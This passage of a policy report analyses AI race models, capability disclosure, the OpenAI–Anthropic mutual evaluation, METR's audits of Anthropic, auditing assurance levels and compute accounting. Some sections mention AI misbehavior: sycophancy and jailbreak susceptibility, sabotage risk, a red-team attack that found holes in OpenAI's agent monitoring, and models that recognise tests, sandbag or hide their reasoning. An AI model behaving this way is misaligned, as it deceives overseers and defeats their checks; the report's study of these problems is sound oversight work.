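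Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In an example with *μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. At these values, Armstrong's formulas give almost the same risk, 49%, for private and public knowledge, so the advantage of openness at low *m* comes entirely from luck. Two evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful when they know that a small lead guarantees little, while a state that cannot see how close its rival is changes its behavior much less.

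The threshold of 6 applies only to this example, and nobody can measure *m* for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using people's confidence about the research as a rough guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready. It spent far more on speed, and went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

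Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if races generally become more decisive as they go on, openness about capabilities helps most at the beginning and does most harm near the end. They warned in 2023 that hype about language models could make states take needless risks, because experts still thought transformative AI was decades away. That expectation has not lasted. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. People who expected decades of slow progress would hardly have done this. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, AI has probably moved toward the range where news of a close race is dangerous.

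### The missile gap and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by whether the states knew about it:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear program | High risk: the "missile gap" |
| Public knowledge | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

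The missile gap was a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The United States raced to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

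Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its real strength. The dates only partly support this. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The case is better evidence that unverified boasts can start a race than that learning the truth will stop it.

Accurate news of a rival's progress set off the space race. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite program, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone learned that the Americans were slightly behind. Eisenhower promptly gave priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the country's first satellite reached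 orbit in January 1958.

The other two cases fit less well. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race, which the paper credits to secrecy. But the superpowers were decades ahead of South Africa, so it is odd to call this a small gap. Most states without nuclear weapons accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because a race against the nuclear powers would be hopeless. But they also get access to peaceful nuclear technology and risk severe international retaliation if they cheat, so it is hard to say how much of their restraint comes from knowing they are behind.

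In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI companies can cause accidents without winning. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states take fewer precautions, because each now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If enmity is 0.9, both sides contribute equally to the risk, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, their safety level is 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions matter.

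### Laggards who gamble

In these models, a close race is more dangerous. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, find that a race can be safer when the rivals are level, mainly because the states in their model can wait.

Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each can always see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

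A laggard's behavior depends on how far behind it is and how much it hates losing. If its technology is too weak to have much chance, it gives up. If it has a real chance and strongly hates losing, it deploys the best version it has before it knows how to do so safely. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each such attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard catches up by one level, it can deploy something equally capable with a 1% chance of disaster, so catching up makes everyone safer in this case. If the laggard only moderately hates losing or its technology is poor, it waits until it has caught up, and in that case catching up raises the risk.

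Stafford and colleagues compare rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck may not risk getting caught cheating, and those who are hopelessly behind give up. But those who are behind but still in contention can win only by cutting a corner. The leader may respond to a rival in that position by taking more risks, to finish before the rival causes a disaster that would hurt them both.

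The disagreement with Armstrong is about whether evenly matched rivals have to act now or can wait. If they have to act now, each must cut corners on safety to get ahead. If they can wait, each has a fair chance of winning later with a safer system, and would lose that chance by gambling on a less safe one now. An AI company that expects its rival to release a competing model next month is closer to the first situation, while a government with years to develop a military system may be closer to the second.

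Both states in this model always know where they stand, so it does not compare openness with secrecy. It does suggest that the most dangerous news to give a bitter rival is that it is behind but still has a chance. Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which rivals can no longer keep secrets. Two hostile states at the same level might then take fewer risks, but laggards that had been too weak to compete would become strong enough to try. This second effect comes from stealing the technology itself, which goes well beyond learning how good it is.

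### When a leader chooses what to reveal

In practice, a company often decides whether to publish evidence about its own models, a choice the discussion so far has left out. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders patch their systems and showed competitors that Anthropic had built a model good enough to find the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing."

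Ding models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning leads outsiders to put defenses in place, which benefits the laboratory too. But a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A more advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often.

Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be advanced. Giving a warning adds 2 to a laboratory's payoff. Preparing the evidence subtracts a random amount between 0 and 10, and a faster rival subtracts 4 if the laboratory is advanced and 2 if it is less advanced. In the model's equilibrium, advanced laboratories give a warning 10% of the time and less advanced ones 15% of the time. Half of all warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories,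 so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after a quarter of warnings.

Now suppose a government subsidy raises the value of a warning to 4. The reporting rates double to 20% and 30%, and the rival now speeds up after half of all warnings, so there are twice as many warnings and four times as many accelerations. An observer who checked the warnings would see no problem, because they are all true and half still come from advanced laboratories.

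Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident, even when they speed up the rival, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory would not accept the extra competition unless the warning did more good than harm. Outside rewards remove this guarantee because they give the laboratory another reason to warn. Ding's model also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, much as a large gap does in the Emery-Xu model.

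There is little evidence that real companies behave like this. OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access program for cybersecurity soon after Anthropic's announcement, but that program had existed since February. Ding says that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### What people do in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated a race like this with people recruited online, who were paid according to how they did. They matched participants in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

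In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The player with the most steps won 100 points, or 50 each if they tied.

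A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk and kept the points from the individual rounds. After each round, each player could see the other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

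These rules make it very tempting to be slightly less careful than a careful rival. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, it has a 10% chance of a setback and otherwise wins the whole prize, averaging about 99 points. If both always play Unsafe, they average about 7 points each.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.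 That group chose Unsafe significantly more often, 64% of the time.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either move would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time after a rival's unsafe move.

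The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the same regression, each step ahead had a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), so each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among people who had just played Unsafe, those ahead were somewhat more likely to play it again. The effect also loses statistical significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113), and it has the opposite sign in simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all situations.

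Even the apparent response to a rival's move is uncertain. Some pairs may have played more unsafely than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices correlate even if neither responded to the other. In another regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's move falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations and warn that these do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

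The experiment suggests that people respond more consistently to what a rival has just done than to how far ahead it is. A rival's last move is information about its conduct, so reliable evidence that a competitor had been careful might calm its rivals. The experiment cannot show this directly, because every participant saw both the rival's position and its moves. Nobody has yet run a follow-up in which some pairs see each other's position, some see each other's moves and some see neither.

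### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han repeated the game with language models as the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they first refitted the human data and got almost the same coefficients, including 0.606 for the rival's previous move. They then compared people with seven models over the first five rounds. People played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini models.

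The models also differed in what seemed to guide them. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each unsafe choice from five facts about the race, and measured how much it relied on each fact. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but 4% for GPT-5-nano. The gap in progress carried 44% of the weight for GPT-5-nano and 14% for people. But GPT-5-nano played Unsafe so rarely that the program largely failed to predict when it would.

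In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which looks like a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is partly because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to end up in front. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the role of position in the human experiment.

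It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The test did not include the seven models that were compared with people. Results from the simulated race are a poor guide to what AI companies will do in a real one.

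### What if rivals could check each other's safety?

In the formal models where disclosure raises risk, rivals learn each other's capability or progress, but they cannot agree on a level of safety and check that everyone keeps to it. A finding that it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities is therefore no evidence that checking their conduct is dangerous.

In the Armstrong model, a verified agreement can benefit both teams, even the one that is certain to lose. Without an agreement, if two teams with *e* = 0.5 both know that one is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%, and the average payoff is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard. If an agreement required both to be fully safe, the leader would still win, but there would be no disaster and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

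The laggard would still be tempted to cheat. By secretly cutting its safety level to just below 0.8, it could win the race and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. This temptation exists whenever the gap is smaller than *e*, so teams that know they are close most need to check each other's conduct. As in the repeated games of the previous section, they would have to catch cheating before the race was over.

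Armstrong and colleagues mention the possibility of such agreements. They caution that hiding capabilities, which can reduce risk in their model, can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research.

Verifying some promises requires checking capability itself. In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model, a restrained leader advances only a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses, while a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. Each can follow this plan only if it knows how capable the other is. Similarly, two companies that agreed to stop at a certain level of hacking ability could not confirm that both had stopped without learning a good deal about how close they were.

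## What have outside audits and mutual tests established about companies?

Rivals can avoid some of this exposure by having a third-party auditor, independent of the developer, do the inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for the most advanced AI companies. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at AVERI, which promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work at groups that would probably carry out the audits, so they stand to gain from demand for them.

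### How an audit supports a claim

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for hacking ability before its own staff start using it. The auditor first has to decide what to examine, because looking only at the model on sale would tell it nothing about models the company keeps for internal use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. They want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because a system can do harm even if no customer ever uses it.

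An auditor with black-box access can send prompts to a model and read the answers, much as a customer does. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and gray-box access falls in between. Even white-box access would not be enough to check the claim about hacking tests, because the auditor would also need dated test logs, records of when staff could first use each model, and interviews with people who can explain any gaps.

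How records are chosen for an audit matters because a company can prepare its best ones for inspection. Suppose it has 50 test records and has faked five. An auditor who picks 10 at random and reruns the tests has a 69% chance of including at least one fake, and one who picks 20 has a 93% chance. If the company picks the records, the chance may be zero.

Brundage and colleagues also want rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public, normally including competitors, might get a summary or a redacted version. Developers change their systems constantly, so an audit's conclusions can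 become misleading within days or weeks. Each conclusion should therefore state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit should not inspire as much confidence as a three-year one, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. The last column gives their view of readiness in January 2026.

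| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, sample logs, computing records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
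| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

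Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade", is for rivals who do not trust each other. They think the United States and China may need it to verify cooperation on basic safety standards. They argue that someone who expects a company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on even an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

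In the assurance game described earlier, an imperfect test could be enough for less suspicious rivals if cheats failed it much more often than honest companies did. An AAL-2 audit might be such a test for careless companies, since it can catch cherry-picked test results and policies that staff ignore, but it would be much less effective against a skilled liar. If 95% of honest companies and 90% of skilled liars pass, a pass raises a rival's confidence that the company is honest from 50% to only 51%.

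Cost is unlikely to deter companies that spend billions on computing. Speed could be a bigger problem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, impatient companies had to catch cheating within a month, and an AAL-2 audit takes longer than that unless the auditor keeps monitoring between reports.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its own models so that those safeguards would not interfere with the tests.

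Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users when it should not have. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

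Competitors have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and some motive to look for them, yet each company published some results that favored the other. But the tests covered models that anyone could already use. Neither company saw the other's logs or unreleased models, and neither could tell whether the other tested its models on time or kept its safeguards on internally. These limits also meant that the exercise revealed little about which company was ahead. OpenAI cautioned that exact comparisons were difficult because the companies had different access and each knew its own models better. The two companies do not seem to have published a later round.

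Rivals cannot count on this kind of access. In July 2025, shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, the interface through which customers' programs use a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so under a clause about competing products, and that press coverage mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

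METR, a nonprofit in California that tests advanced models, has examined a single company in much more depth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. Anthropic let METR compare the public draft of the report with an unredacted one. METR cautioned that its methods would not yet be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

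Later reviews examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey asking staff how much its models helped them. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and cited its earlier research on how poorly people judge such effects.

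Anthropic issued another report in August. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could read both the public and private versions of that report, which differed slightly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The numerical difference is small, but readers of the public version would have thought the speed-up was well below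 the threshold. Only someone with access to both versions could have found the discrepancy.

On November 5, METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In time and access, the assessment most resembles an AAL-2 audit.

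METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

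When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be moving at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

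### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

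Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The terms it announced in October 2026 give it a narrower right. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. It is unclear how much more the public will learn, since Anthropic can still demand redaction of the model-building details that competitors most want.

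The November assessment was mainly about how fast Anthropic is progressing, which is information about its competitive standing. A competitor could learn from it that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace, but much less about how carefully Anthropic was working. Public coverage also left out some of the uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opened its summary by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stated that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress.

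In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A rival that had doubted OpenAI's August announcement of stronger monitoring could now be confident that a monitoring system existed and that a determined attacker could get past parts of it.

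METR has also examined several rivals together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public evidence METR could use publicly. This lets one auditor apply the same standard to four competitors without revealing their secrets to each other, though each company can withhold the evidence its competitors might most want to see.

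### Is the tested model the one on sale?

An honest audit of a model is of little use if the company then serves a different one. Abraham and Bucknall examined this gap in August 2026. They scored nine companies that offer their models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about how well they document changes. The average score was 44% of the maximum. Their main finding concerns the link between published test results and the model that customers actually use:

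| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions of its models | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| The exact version behind those results | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request versions with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and nothing in the document connects the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released model, because it said that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, some of its results on dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

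A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a series of models over 19 months. A company can also alter a model's behavior without changing the model itself, by editing its hidden instructions or the filters that screen its answers.

Abraham and Bucknall looked only at what outsiders can see, and only one of them did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. Their study shows that a rival could not use public information to rule out that a company had tested one model and deceptively sold another. It does not show that any company did this.

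They argue that willing companies could close much of the gap. Replicate, which hosts models for other developers, labels each version with a hash, a short code computed from the version's files that changes if anything in them changes. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version, but still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match it. An AAL-2 auditor could also build a statistical profile of the audited model's behavior and compare it with the behavior of the model on sale.

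Contracts can also hinder testing. Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. Cohere had the second-highest score for documenting changes but explicitly prohibits benchmarking. A competitor that tests a rival's public claims may therefore be breaking the rival's terms.

### Rankings, and models that recognize tests

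Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models by how often they cheat on tasks. A ranking of finished models is only indirect evidence of how careful each company is, but it gives competitors a public reason to improve. A company embarrassed by its rank can fix its model without learning anyone's secrets, and customers can see whether it has done so.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave better than they would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence if the model might have recognized the test. Auditors have often looked for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

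Brundage and colleagues assign this problem to AAL-2, the level at which auditors use some access to a model's internals to help them look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Outsiders who have only the public interface have fewer ways to detect it.

### Who pays the auditor, and who may talk to it

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units of text AI companies normally charge for. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they examine and should not depend on them financially or operationally.

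Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside, and also points out that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

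METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. It publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and it later questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold. A captured auditor would be unlikely to do either. But Gyges is right that METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, and that two and a half people are a small team for a company of that size. The October arrangement expanded the team to six, according to Syzov, and gave them company laptops, office space and internal tools.

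Brundage and colleagues would go further and require, from AAL-3 upward, that someone other than the company pay the auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies.

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who disagree with the company about why. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell outsiders have reason to say little, even to an evaluator their company invited. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. A rival would have good reason to ask for clear written rules on what employees may tell auditors before relying on an audit.

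### Audits by law and by promise

So far, companies have mostly chosen their own auditors and decided what the auditors could see. Illinois will be the first US state to change this. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a broader system in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would examine the most powerful models. The draft appeared in early June 2026, around the same time as OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, according to Khan (2026).

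Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies and helped develop the idea of these organizations, defended the draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would decide how much risk is acceptable, with help from other agencies and outside experts. The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the center at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

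Hadfield compares this to a crash test and distinguishes it from an audit of whether a company has kept its word. The distinction matters to a rival because a competitor whose product proves safe enough in a crash test may still have broken a promise about internal testing. Hadfield admits that adequate tests do not exist yet, but she thinks a paid market for verification would help create them.

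A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 illustrates what such a body might do. In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the model days after its launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and said rival models could do the same things. According to Hadfield, the government had shown almost none of its evidence, and there was no neutral body to settle the matter.

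The companies' broadest promise so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed this one-page document on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It has four layers of controls and auditing. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main terms:

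- Companies put "robust internal controls" in place.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's control and monitoring systems work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from internal and external auditors and from the teams that run the controls.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The text leaves room for governments to turn these steps into "laws and regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the pact as deliberately light-touch. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

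The external auditor is the most useful part for rivals, because all six companies have now accepted the principle of external audits. But one company could give an auditor three weeks with a public interface, another could give it an office and years of access, and both could say they had complied. To compare them, a rival would need to know each audit's level of assurance as well as its verdict.

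### Have competitors changed course?

Audits have probably influenced the companies that underwent them. On November 10, 2026, five days after METR questioned Anthropic's position on its warning threshold, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's work contributed to the disclosure, but Anthropic did not credit METR.

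Effects on the audited company's competitors are harder to find. No company is known to have strengthened a safeguard, delayed a release or slowed its research because an audit showed that a competitor was being careful. We also know of no company that has invoked the conditional clauses in its safety policy because an audit showed a lack of care by a competitor. Few audits have been deep enough to justify such decisions, and most of those few are only months old.

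Competitors have responded somewhat more clearly to the idea of being audited. In September 2026, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would accept them without waiting for others. Later that month, its main American rivals signed an accord that included external auditors. They signed it at the White House, under pressure from a run of safety failures, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence.

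An audit could also have made a rival speed up. In some race models, news like METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast leads the other side to accelerate. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have said that it changed its plans in response, but a company that did would have little reason to announce it.

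## What can be checked by counting chips and computation?

An auditor inside an AI company relies mostly on records the company made itself, but outsiders also have evidence of computing power. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold, utilities know how much electricity a data center uses, and anyone can buy a satellite photograph of its roof.

Compute accounting means keeping and checking records of which AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners used them for. Many proposed AI agreements depend on it because large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose two rivals agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a run at that limit would take one chip about 2.9 million days. A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days.

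Those 30,000 chips would cost $750 million at $25,000 each, the H100 price given in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power use of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so the developer would also need about 30 megawatts day and night.

Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar bottleneck. They keep accounts of uranium and plutonium because obtaining the material is the hardest step in making a bomb (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Nuclear material also emits radiation, which makes it unusually easy to track. AI chips look much like other computer hardware, so inspectors would depend more heavily on accounts of the chips.

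### From the factory to the training run

Verifiers could start by counting new chips at the factory, because production depends on so few companies. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each chip would have a permanent serial number, and every company that handled it would be responsible for it until the next one took over.

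The buyer would then enter the chip in a register, with its owner and location, and update the entry after selling or moving it. Inspectors could visit the declared data centers and compare serial numbers with the register. Owners would also log what each chip did and for how long.

Verifiers could then look for mismatches. If factories shipped 1.1 million chips to a country and companies there registered one million, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. If a data center's operator reported that its chips were idle but the site drew 30 megawatts around the clock, an inspector would have reason to investigate.

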